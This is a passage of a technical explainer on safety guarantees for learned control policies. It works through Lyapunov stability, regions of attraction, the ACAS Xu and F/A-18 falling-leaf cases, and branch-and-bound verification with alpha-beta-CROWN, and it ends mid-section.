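# Safety properties beyond local stability for learned control policies

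## Controllers, stability and what a guarantee consists of

A controller is a rule that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action. A thermostat, for example, reads one temperature and sets one switch. An autopilot works the same way but uses many measurements. In a learned controller, the rule is a function produced by training, usually a neural network, and is called a policy in machine learning. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists drone racing, legged robots, power electronics and medication tapering among the uses of learning in control.

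The classical guarantee for such a system is local stability, which means that the system returns to a chosen operating point after a small enough push. Local stability does not establish how large a push the system can tolerate, what states it passes through on its way back, or what happens when conditions change, all of which matter for an aircraft or a robot that works near people. These are separate questions, but each can be stated precisely using the same few definitions.

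### The closed loop

Write x for the state, the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment (position and velocity, for instance), and u for the action. Control engineers call the system itself the plant, and a function f describes how it responds to action u in state x. A policy π supplies the action, u = π(x). Putting the policy into the plant gives the closed loop, which takes one of two forms:

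- in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), where f gives the rate of change of the state;
- in discrete time, x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))), where f gives the next state outright.

With π fixed, the starting state determines all future states, which together form the trajectory. Physical systems move continuously, while digital controllers act at intervals, so both continuous-time and discrete-time models are used. Schoellig and colleagues describe discrete-time models as predominant in learning-based control. Their general formulation also includes disturbances and measurement noise. The definitions below omit both, assuming that the controller knows the state exactly and that nothing else acts on the plant.

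### Stability in words and in quantifiers

An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop stays if nothing disturbs it. In continuous time the rate of change there is zero, and in discrete time the next state equals the current one. Shifting the coordinates puts the equilibrium at 0, so ‖x‖ is the distance from it.

| Property | In words | In quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | Trajectories stay as close as one likes, provided they start close enough | For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0 |
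| Local asymptotic stability | Trajectories that start close enough stay close and converge | Lyapunov stability, and there is an r > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < r implies x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ |
| Region of attraction | All the starting states from which the loop converges | The set of x(0) for which x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ |
| Global asymptotic stability | The equilibrium is stable and every trajectory converges to it | Lyapunov stability, and x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ for every x(0) |

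Asymptotic stability requires both stability, meaning that trajectories starting close enough to the equilibrium stay close to it, and convergence to the equilibrium. A system can converge without being stable if every nearby trajectory ends at the equilibrium but first travels far from it, however close it started. Schoellig and colleagues combine the two conditions in a single inequality, ‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k), where the bound β grows with the initial distance from the equilibrium and shrinks to zero over time.

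The definition requires only that some radius r exists, however small, so a loop that recovers only from pushes of up to a millionth of a millimetre is locally asymptotically stable. From here on, "local stability" means local asymptotic stability.

### A controller with two neurons

A very small system is enough to try these definitions out. Its state is a single number x, and its plant is

dx/dt = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

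With no action (u = 0) the state grows like e^t, much as an upright pole falls faster the further it leans. The limit on u stands for a motor of finite strength. The controller is a network with two neurons,

u = −[ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1],

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For x between −1/2 and 1/2, the first neuron gives 2x + 1 and the second gives 0, so u = −2x. Above 1/2 the difference between the neurons is always 2, and u = −1. Below −1/2 both neurons give 0, and u = +1. So the network pushes back in proportion to the error until it reaches the motor's limit, and there it saturates.

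The usual test for local stability is linearisation, which approximates the closed loop near the equilibrium using its slope there (or, with several state variables, the matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian) and checks the eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Here the loop near 0 is dx/dt = x − 2x = −x. Its only eigenvalue is the slope, −1, so the loop is locally stable.

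Here the straight line is exact for |x| ≤ 1/2. A trajectory that starts in this range follows x(t) = x(0)e^(−t), so one that starts at 0.4 falls to about 0.02 after three units of time. The definitions hold with δ equal to the smaller of ε and 1/2, and r = 1/2. The eigenvalue cannot be used to predict what happens from starts beyond 1/2, where the controller has saturated.

With the same plant and network, stability can depend on how often the controller samples the state. Suppose a digital controller reads x once every h units of time and holds u constant in between. Solving the plant equation over one interval gives x(k+1) = e^h x(k) + (e^h − 1)u(k), and with u = −2x this becomes x(k+1) = (2 − e^h) x(k). A discrete-time loop is asymptotically stable when its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, which here means h below ln 3, or about 1.10. At h = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.89 and the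 state shrinks steadily. At h = 1.2 it is −1.32, so near 0 each reading is further from 0 than the last and on the opposite side.

### Lyapunov's theorem

The equations are easy to solve for one number and two neurons, but usually impractical to solve for a network with thousands of weights. In his 1892 thesis, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave a method that doesn't require solving them. It uses a function V of the state that behaves like the energy of a machine with friction, though V need not be physical energy.

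In continuous time the theorem runs as follows. Let f and π be continuous, and let V be a continuously differentiable function on some neighbourhood D of the equilibrium, with

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other x in D;
- dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 at every x in D other than 0.

Then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If dV/dt is only known to be zero or negative, the equilibrium is still Lyapunov stable, but convergence does not follow. For a global result, both conditions must hold on the whole state space, and V must grow without limit as ‖x‖ does. In discrete time, the second condition is instead that V decreases at every step.

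Why does a decreasing function prove so much? Take a small sphere of radius ε around the equilibrium, inside D. On the sphere V has a smallest value m, which is positive. Since V is continuous and zero at the centre, there is a smaller ball, of radius δ, in which V stays below m. A trajectory that starts in this ball can never reach the sphere, because V would have to rise to m on the way, and V only falls. That is Lyapunov stability. (A discrete-time trajectory could jump over the sphere in one step; continuity of the closed loop rules this out for starts close enough to 0.)

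The trajectory also converges to the equilibrium. V keeps falling along the trajectory but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay in a closed region that excludes the equilibrium, where V falls at no less than some fixed positive rate. V would then drop below c in finite time, which is a contradiction. So c = 0, and V is zero only at the equilibrium.

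For the two-neuron controller, V = x² is a Lyapunov function on |x| ≤ 1/2. Its rate of change there is 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at 0.

A function like V is a certificate. Its inequalities apply to individual states, but they prove a property of every trajectory without simulation. For larger networks, a computer program has to check the inequalities over a whole region. Under mild conditions, every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function like V, but there is no general method for finding one.

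### How learned policies arise

The two-neuron network can be written by hand, but larger ones are trained. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions in a simulator or on the machine itself, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to increase a total numerical reward. For a pole on a cart, Schoellig and colleagues use a reward that is high when the pole is upright, the cart is near the middle of its track and the rotation is slow. Their overview lists the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model of the plant as "none intrinsic". Imitation learning fits the network to recorded pairs of state and action, taken from a human expert or from a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The network is often much faster to run, but its approximation errors can break constraints that the original satisfied. A more recent approach trains the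 controller together with its certificate. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising this approach. They paired a network that served as the candidate V with a falsifier, a program that looks for states where the Lyapunov conditions fail. Later work often feeds such counterexamples back into training. Another line of work, which *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) traces to Kolter and Manek in 2019, learns a model of the dynamics and corrects it so that V decreases by construction. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still describes the combined task of synthesis and formal certification as challenging.

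### The three parts of a guarantee

However a policy arose, a formal guarantee about it has the same ingredients. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set them out for AI systems in general:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world around it;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
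- a verifier, which supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

They do not present the scheme as new, and name a program that Newell and Simon published in 1961 as arguably the first with separate components for the three jobs. Their definition adds the condition that the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. The verifier must also give a quantitative result, for example an outright proof of success or a bound on the probability of failure.

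In the running example, the world model is dx/dt = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and exact, continuous readings of x. The specification is local stability of 0, and the verifier is the short calculation with V = x². The guarantee depends on all three. If the controller reads x only every 1.2 units of time, the model is false and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the calculation is correct.

For larger systems the verifier is software, and its most important quality is soundness. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, but it may fail to reach an answer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies such a verifier to control problems, with three possible results: "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

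Dalrymple and colleagues estimate how much errors in a model can weaken a guarantee that relies on it. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that lower bound is only about 37 per cent. They consider specifications routine in automated controller design, where "stay in this region" is easy to formalise, but far harder to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Researchers disagree about how far formal guarantees can extend to such open-ended settings.

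### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with specifications that relate inputs to outcomes, and in control the difference is large. The two-neuron network's action never exceeds 1 in size and always has the opposite sign to x. Both facts hold whatever plant the network controls. But with the plant dx/dt = 3x + u, the loop near 0 is dx/dt = 3x − 2x = x, so the state moves away from 0.

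ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft, is a full-scale example. It advises the aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its rules fill a very large table, and researchers proposed compressing an early version into 45 neural networks. Those networks became a standard test for verification tools, mostly on input-output properties, such as whether the networks advise a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety guarantee must also include the aircraft's dynamics. Sensible advice at one moment does not determine how the aircraft will respond or what the advice will be a few seconds later.

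Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the closed loop. They rounded the states to a grid, started from every near-collision (the two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally) and worked backwards one second at a time, searching for a chain of states that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. Whenever they found one, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. Even so, a search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that the original networks allowed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advice turned it back into that path.

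Random testing would rarely have found such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, fewer than one in ten batches of that size could be expected to contain any. They did prove a narrower claim, that no route leads to a near-collision when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The check covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof holds for the loop with rounded states, under the same favourable assumptions.

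## Why a proof of local stability does not show that a controller is safe

Suppose someone has proved that a learned controller is locally stable. To conclude that it is safe to deploy, they need at least six further premises, and each of them can fail:

- The system starts inside the region of attraction and stays there. If the two-neuron loop starts at x = 1.2, the controller pushes back with its full force of 1, the plant pushes outwards with 1.2, and the state grows without limit.
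- Converging does no harm on the way. A drone can return to its hover point along a path that passes through a person.
- The model is the plant. In a simulated running robot described in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), the friction in the joints changes after 200,000 steps of use, and policies that cannot adapt then struggle.
- Disturbances are small. A steady outward push of 0.6 carries the two-neuron loop from 0 past 1/2 and then away for good, although the motor can push back with a force of 1.
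- Nobody responds to the policy. Drivers who learn that an automated car always gives way can cut in front of it.
- The task is to hold one equilibrium. A delivery robot that always returns to its charging dock is stable there and delivers nothing.

A system can start outside its controller's region of attraction, or do damage on its way back to equilibrium, even if the model is perfect, there is no disturbance and nobody else is present.

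### The falling leaf

From the early 1980s, the US Navy's F/A-18 Hornet fighters repeatedly went out of control in flight. Many of these incidents involved the falling leaf, in which the aircraft rolls and yaws from side to side while its nose swings up and down. In the slow form, each cycle takes about seven seconds. The angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, ranges from −5 to 60 degrees, and the sideslip, the sideways angle of the airflow, reaches 40 degrees in both directions. The Navy lost several aircraft this way. In 2001 the Navy's air systems command and Boeing revised the control law, the rule that turns measurements into movements of the control surfaces. The new law suppressed the falling leaf in flight tests with aggressive manoeuvres.

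The original F/A-18 control law had passed extensive validation. Engineers normally validate a control law by linearising the closed loop at many trim points, which are steady flight conditions, and then running random simulations of the full nonlinear model. *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, a two-part 2010 study by Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, compared the old and new laws using these two methods and others. A simulation could reproduce the falling leaf, so the aerodynamic model was not the reason validation missed it. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of suitable analysis tools.

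The linear analysis covers eight trim points. It is classically measured by two margins. The gain margin is how much the feedback strength can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much delay the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. Certification typically requires a gain margin of at least 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. At the trim point with the worst margins, both control laws met these requirements comfortably and hardly differed. They also differed little in a stricter test that varies all the control channels at once, where both had a phase margin of only about 40 degrees in turns with sideslip.

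µ analysis, a more advanced linear tool, finds the smallest model error of a given form that makes the loop unstable. When Chakraborty and colleagues allowed errors that mix the aileron, rudder and stabilator channels, the revised control law tolerated errors about 50 per cent larger than the original could. When they kept the errors in each channel separate, the difference nearly vanished. Linear analysis could therefore have given a warning if the engineers had tested for errors that mix channels. However, simulations of the linearised models do not reproduce the falling leaf.

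The nonlinear analysis estimates the region of attraction around one trim point, a turn at 35 degrees of bank without sideslip. It looks for the largest ellipsoid of a fixed shape that fits inside the region, with a number β for its size. At β = 1 the ellipsoid extends 10 degrees from the trim point in sideslip, 25 degrees in angle of attack and comparable amounts in the other states, and its widths grow with the square root of β. Chakraborty and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

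1. They took a nine-state model of the aircraft and dropped speed, pitch angle and heading, which matter little for the falling leaf. One state for the controller brought the total to seven.
2. They approximated the closed loop by a cubic polynomial, fitted at 60,000 grid points.
3. They searched for a polynomial Lyapunov function that proves convergence from as large an ellipsoid as possible. The proof requires certain polynomials never to be negative, which a computer can establish by writing each one as a sum of squares. The resulting β is a lower bound.
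4. They ran 2 million simulations for each law, starting on the surface of a large ellipsoid and shrinking it slightly whenever a trajectory diverged. The smallest β with a diverging start is an upper bound.

| Measure | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder gain margin, worst trim point | 21.8 dB | 21.7 dB |
| Rudder phase margin, worst trim point | 69.5° | 70.8° |
| Aileron gain margin, worst trim point | 43.4 dB | 37.1 dB |
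| Smallest destabilising error across channels, turns with sideslip | 0.325 | 0.492 |
| Lower bound on β, Lyapunov function from the linearised loop | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Lower bound on β, best Lyapunov function of degree 2 | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Lower bound on β, best Lyapunov function of degree 4 | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Upper bound on β, from simulation | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The revised law's lower bound of 4.299 is above the original law's upper bound of 2.298, so the revised law ranks higher wherever the true values lie within their bounds. In seven dimensions, the revised law's proven ellipsoid has about 14 times the volume of the original's. The Lyapunov function from the linearised loop is also valid, but its bounds are hundreds of times too small to be useful.

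These bounds apply to a polynomial model of simplified control laws at a single trim point. The revised law's ellipsoid extends about twice as far in each state as the range used for the polynomial fit. It includes angles of attack from −32 to 72 degrees, but the underlying aerodynamic model is valid only from 0 to 60. Chakraborty and colleagues checked the approximation at 30,000 random points for each law and found errors below 10 per cent at about 90 per cent of them, but they describe these checks as heuristic. They also knew in advance which law had failed. The larger region is consistent with the flight record but does not by itself prove why the revised law works.

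The Hornet's control law was a conventional design with no neural network. The simplified versions of the old and new laws differ by just two feedback gains, one for sideslip and one for its rate of change.

### Damage on the way back

A loop can converge from every starting state and still hit something first. Take the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂,

where x₁ is the distance from a target in metres and x₂ is a second state that feeds into it. Both eigenvalues are −1. The system is linear, so local stability is also global here, and the region of attraction is the whole plane.

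If the system starts at (0, 1), exactly on target in x₁, then x₂(t) = e^(−t) and x₁(t) = 10te^(−t). Its distance from the target in x₁ rises from 0 to 10/e, about 3.68 metres, at t = 1, and falls below a centimetre by t = 10. If there is a wall at x₁ = 3, the system hits it at about t = 0.49.

The collision is consistent with local stability. If the system started closer to the equilibrium, at (0, 0.8), it would peak at 2.94 and miss the wall. An eigenvalue proof shows that the system is safe if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, but not how close it must start.

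The cause is that the system's matrix L, the table of coefficients that turns the state into its rate of change, is not normal. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. *Krylov methods for large-scale dynamical systems* (2023) explains that short-term and long-term stability coincide for normal matrices, so temporary growth is impossible. For non-normal matrices, disturbances may grow by several orders of magnitude before they decay. A simple test is to find the largest eigenvalue of the average of L and its transpose. If it is positive, some trajectories must move away from the equilibrium at first, as *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) notes. In the example, this eigenvalue is 4. If the coupling is k instead of 10, the eigenvalue is k/2 − 1, so the distance from the equilibrium can grow only if k is above 2.

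But that distance depends on the choice of units. Measuring x₂ in units one-tenth the size reduces the coupling to 1, and the test no longer indicates any growth. The starting state is then (0, 10), and the distance falls steadily from 10, but x₁ still reaches 3.68 metres. An engineer therefore has to check directly whether the system hits the wall.

Feedback can create this kind of growth. *Nonnormality and the localized control of extended systems* applies the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard optimal design, to systems spread out in space. The resulting loops are stable, but their temporary amplification grows exponentially with system size. Wu (2026), in *Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect in simulated systems that had the same eigenvalues and differed only in the directions of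 their eigenvectors. As the eigenvectors moved closer together, the peak gain (the largest factor by which the state can grow) rose almost in proportion. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the peak gain averaged 9.28 over four flight scenarios. That figure comes from a linear approximation and depends on how the states are scaled, so it indicates a risk rather than an observed crash.

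*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* points out that optimising the usual reinforcement learning objective does not ensure good short-term behaviour. The designer has to write any stability or safety requirements into the costs, and the policy may still violate them during learning. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) proves that the frequency of a power grid eventually converges. Because the theorem gives no rate, the training adds separate terms for the transient, including the speed of convergence and the control effort.

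### Stability and safety are different properties

In control, safety usually means that the state never leaves a set of permitted states. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a safety guarantee this way: every trajectory that starts in a chosen subset of the permitted states stays in that subset forever. Convergence is not part of the definition. (The certificates for this property are barrier functions.)

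A system can also be safe without converging. With dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, a trajectory from (0, 1) circles the origin forever at a distance of 1, so it never comes near a wall at 3. Similarly, a thermostat that switches a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21 keeps the room's temperature cycling within a range that most people find comfortable.

In some tasks, the main requirement is on the path the system takes. *Adaptive Override Control under High-Relative-Degree Nonovershooting Constraints* (2025) deals with systems whose output must stay on one side of a reference signal. Crossing the signal even briefly is a safety violation, however well the output tracks it afterwards.

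A Lyapunov function can still rule out some collisions. In the wall example, V = x₁² + 30x₂² decreases along every trajectory. It equals 30 at (0, 1), so x₁² cannot exceed 30 on the trajectory from that start, and x₁ stays below 5.48. This proves that the trajectory cannot hit a wall at 6. The bound is too loose to rule out a collision with the wall at 3, and the exact solution shows that one occurs.

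The same example shows that the region of attraction, which is often used to describe the safety of neural controllers, is an incomplete measure of it. A system with an unlimited region can still hit a wall. The region does matter a great deal, as the Hornet showed, because it measures how much the system can recover from. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) calls estimating it a promising method for quantifying safety. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves both constraint satisfaction and stability for a network that imitates a slower controller. The loop keeps both properties if the network stays within a set error of the original controller.

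Cao and colleagues compared their own method, which combines a network with a model-based controller, with a network trained without the controller and rewarded for decreasing a Lyapunov-type function. On a simulated cart-pole, the network alone was safe from a much smaller area of starting states. On a four-legged robot with limits on body height, heading and speed, the network alone broke the limits in all four tests, on snowy and wet ground, after 10 million training steps. The combined method kept within them after 1 million. These results come from the developers of the combined method, who suggest that the network alone needed more training, and nobody proved that it was stable. The experiment does show that a controller rewarded for meeting a stability condition in training still has to be checked against the safety limits.

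### How far local analysis goes

The best reasons to use local analysis are that it takes little computation and is often necessary. A controller meant to hold an operating point can't do its job if the loop is unstable there, whatever further analysis shows. For the Hornet's seven-state loop, Chakraborty and colleagues needed about 12 to 16 seconds to bound the region of attraction with a linear model, but between seven and eight hours with the cubic model and a Lyapunov function of degree 4. They put the practical limit of the nonlinear method at about seven to ten states.

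If one locally stable system feeds another, the pair is also locally stable. The wall example connects two copies of dx/dt = −x in this way. Neither copy overshoots alone, but the pair does, so connecting systems that behave well in the short term does not guarantee that the pair will too.

A global guarantee is not always a sensible goal either. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) argues that real systems may not have or need a globally stabilising controller, because their states and actions are limited. In such cases, engineers often want a proof of local stability and an estimate of the region of attraction.

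Margins extend a local proof by showing how wrong the model can be near an operating point, and analysis at many points extends it to many steady conditions. Neither measures how far the state can stray from those conditions. The eight trim points in the Hornet study have angles of attack between 15 and 22 degrees, while the slow falling leaf sweeps through 65 degrees in a few seconds. More trim points would cover more kinds of steady flight, but they would not cover the falling leaf because it is unsteady.

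### What is different about networks

The Hornet's designers faced these limits with a control law of a few gains. A network can make them worse, because its behaviour away from the operating point may change sharply without affecting the local test. Adding one neuron to the running example is enough:

u = −[ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1] + 4 ReLU(x − 1/4).

Below x = 1/4 the new neuron outputs 0, so the eigenvalue at 0 is still −1 and all the linear margins are unchanged. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the loop becomes dx/dt = 3x − 1, which is positive above 1/3. A state that starts at 0.4 moved back towards 0 in the original loop, but in the new one it moves away and never returns. Training data from |x| < 1/4 could not distinguish the two networks.

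To rule out such surprises, a proof has to bound how quickly the slope changes. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet. The loop is comfortably stable, with eigenvalues whose real parts are −7.48 or lower, but the bounds on curvature support the local argument only within a radius of about 0.06 in the model's coordinates. A separate computer proof covers a region beyond that.

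Trained networks can also be very sensitive to small differences in state on larger tasks. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks and measured how quickly trajectories from nearly identical states separate. SAC and TD3 gave stable behaviour on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole. Dreamer V3 produced mild chaos even on those, and all three were chaotic on standing, walking and running. In one walking test, changing the torso angle by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed the motion after about 50 steps. The same simulated bodies were not this sensitive when the controller did nothing, so the policies were responsible. Walking has no single equilibrium to return to, and chaotic trajectories remain within a bounded region that may be safe, but nobody can predict from an approximate measurement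 where in that region the robot will be.

The other difference is that a network comes with no designer's explanation of how it works. In the Hornet, roll-rate feedback to the ailerons damps rolling, and a filter keeps the yaw damper from resisting a steady turn. When the falling leaf appeared, engineers could work out what was missing and add sideslip feedback. A trained network's weights have no documented purposes, so there may be no obvious part to repair, and retraining can change behaviour that engineers had already checked. But the network's formula is completely known, and a verifier can use it to check a whole region of states instead of a single point.

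## How far the stable region extends, and how it is verified

A proof of local stability covers a neighbourhood of unknown size around the equilibrium. The first way to strengthen it is to specify a set and prove that the closed loop converges from every state in that set. An engineer can then compare the set with the pushes and starting errors the machine will encounter. The set must lie inside the region of attraction, but it can be smaller.

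For the two-neuron controller, the whole region of attraction is easy to find. Between −1/2 and 1/2 the loop is dx/dt = −x. Above 1/2 the controller saturates and the loop becomes dx/dt = x − 1, which is negative below 1 and positive above it. The state therefore returns to 0 from any start between 1/2 and 1, stays at 1 if it starts there, and grows without bound from any larger start. The same holds for negative x by symmetry, so the region is exactly |x| < 1. No other controller could enlarge it, because a motor with a maximum force of 1 can't bring the state down from 1 or above.

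V = x² certifies all of this region. For x between 1/2 and 1, V's rate of change is 2x(x − 1), which is negative, and the first section covered the states nearer to 0. The set x² < 1 is a sublevel set of V, meaning the set of all states where V is below a fixed value. Certified regions are usually sublevel sets because a trajectory cannot leave a sublevel set on which V only falls.

Recovery gets slower towards the edge. A trajectory that starts at 0.9 takes about 1.6 time units to get back to 1/2, and one that starts at 0.999 takes about 6.2.

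### The condition a verifier checks

For larger networks, the check needs software. Li and colleagues describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN does it for a discrete-time loop. Write g(x) for the next state. The user supplies a candidate V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, a box B (a range for each state variable), a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1. The verifier then has to show that every x in B satisfies

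(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B), or V(x) ≥ ρ.

If so, the set S of all states in B with V(x) < ρ lies inside the region of attraction. For a state in S, the second alternative is false, so the first must hold. The next state is then in B with V still below ρ, so it is also in S. The same argument applies at every later step, and V falls to at most 1 − κ times its previous value each time. Since V is zero only at the equilibrium, the state converges to it.

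The condition has this "either/or" form because the verifier can check only boxes, while the shape of S depends on V. Checking that V decreases over the whole box would often fail even when V is a good certificate, so the alternative V(x) ≥ ρ exempts the states outside S.

Requiring g(x) to stay in B prevents the state from leaving through a side of the box where V is still below ρ. In continuous time, the motion must not point outwards wherever the sublevel set touches a side of the box. In the earlier wall example, V = x₁² + 30x₂² falls along every trajectory, including one that hits the wall at x₁ = 3. If the box is |x₁| ≤ 3, |x₂| ≤ 1, the velocity on the side x₁ = 3 is −3 + 10x₂, which points outwards when x₂ is above 0.3. The largest usable level is therefore 9 + 30 × 0.09 = 11.7. For trajectories starting at x₁ = 0, this certifies starting values of x₂ up to 0.62, whereas the exact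 solution shows that they miss the wall up to about 0.81.

To apply the discrete-time condition to the running example, replace the differential equation with steps of 0.1 (Euler's method): x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1(x(k) + u(k)). The next state is 0.9x for |x| ≤ 1/2 and 1.1x − 0.1 above 1/2. The true region is still |x| < 1. On the box from −1.2 to 1.2, V = x² rises at x = 1.1, where the next state is 1.11, so a check without the exemption fails. With it, the size of the certified region depends on κ:

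| Rate κ | Largest certified \|x\| | Steps within which V halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.500 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.660 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 0.908 | 35 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 693 |

The condition requires the Lyapunov function V to shrink by at least a fraction κ at each step. A higher κ therefore guarantees faster convergence, but from a smaller set of starting states. If κ is above 0.19, the condition fails at every state except 0, because V never shrinks by more than 19 per cent in a step.

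### Bounding a network over a box

The verifier computes an upper bound on F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) that holds for every state in a box. If the bound is zero or less, V falls fast enough to meet the condition everywhere in the box. Sampling can't prove this, because it leaves infinitely many states between the samples unchecked.

α,β-CROWN treats F as a chain of simple operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs, and encloses each one between two linear functions. Working backwards from the output to the input, it combines these into a single linear bound in x. A linear function is largest at a corner of the box, so finding the maximum takes no search.

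For a ReLU with input z between ℓ and u, the output is exactly z if the whole range is positive and exactly 0 if it is all negative. If the range crosses zero, the verifier bounds the ReLU from above by the line u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) and from below by αz, for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier can adjust α to tighten the result.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the box 0.45 ≤ x ≤ 0.55, which contains the kink at x = 1/2, with κ = 0.02:

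1. The first neuron's input, 2x + 1, is between 1.9 and 2.1. It is always positive, so the output is exactly 2x + 1.
2. The second neuron's input, 2x − 1, is between −0.1 and 0.1. The upper line is (2x − 1)/2 + 0.05, or x − 0.45.
3. The action is u = −2x + ReLU(2x − 1), so u ≤ −x − 0.45. The next state is 1.1x + 0.1u, so g(x) ≤ x − 0.045. With α = 0, the lower line gives g(x) ≥ 0.9x.
4. These bounds put g(x) between 0.405 and 0.505. Over that range, the straight line through the curve's two ends gives g² ≤ 0.91g − 0.204525. For the other square, the tangent at 0.5 gives x² ≥ x − 0.25.
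5. Putting these together, F(x) ≤ −0.07x − 0.000475. The largest value in the box is at x = 0.45, about −0.032.

The bound is negative, so the box passes. The true maximum of F there is about −0.034, so the straight lines lost very little.

Plain interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, fails on the same box. It puts u between −1.1 and −0.8 and g between 0.385 and 0.525, and its bound on F is +0.077. Unlike linear bounds, it does not track how u depends on x, so it combines the largest x with the weakest push, a combination the controller never produces.

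### Splitting the box

Over a larger box the straight lines fit less well, so the bound may be positive even though F is negative everywhere in the box. The verifier then cuts the box in two and bounds each half separately, a procedure called branch-and-bound. The table shows this procedure for 0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, again with κ = 0.02 and with the tangent at the middle of each box.

| Box | Upper bound on F | Result |
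|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | +0.0865 | split |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | +0.0068 | split |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | +0.0204 | split |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | −0.0098 | verified |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | −0.0289 | verified |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | −0.0201 | verified |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | +0.0038 | split |
| 0.75 to 0.825 | −0.0136 | verified |
| 0.825 to 0.9 | −0.0003 | verified |

Nine bounds prove the condition for the whole interval. The smallest boxes are next to 0.9, where F is only −0.0017 and the bound has almost no room for error.

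With several state variables, the verifier also has to choose which side of a box to cut. It can cut the longest side, or the one where the slope of the linear bound times the width of the box is greatest. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, though it doesn't always help. One bounding pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes can grow quickly with dimension. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives a hundred boxes for two variables and a million for six.

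Boxes that contain the equilibrium never pass the check. For a box from 0 to b, the same lines give a bound of 0.245b² at x = 0, which is positive however small b is. Users therefore allow a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, which lets a box of width 0.002 pass. With that tolerance and κ = 0.02, the proof shows only that the state gets within about 0.007 of the equilibrium. In continuous time, the verifier leaves out a small sublevel set around the equilibrium, and the proof shows that trajectories enter it in finite time. In both cases, a separate proof of local stability has to cover the remaining region around the equilibrium. That proof is easy here because the loop is exactly linear for |x| ≤ 1/2.

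In practice, α,β-CROWN runs the cheapest checks first:

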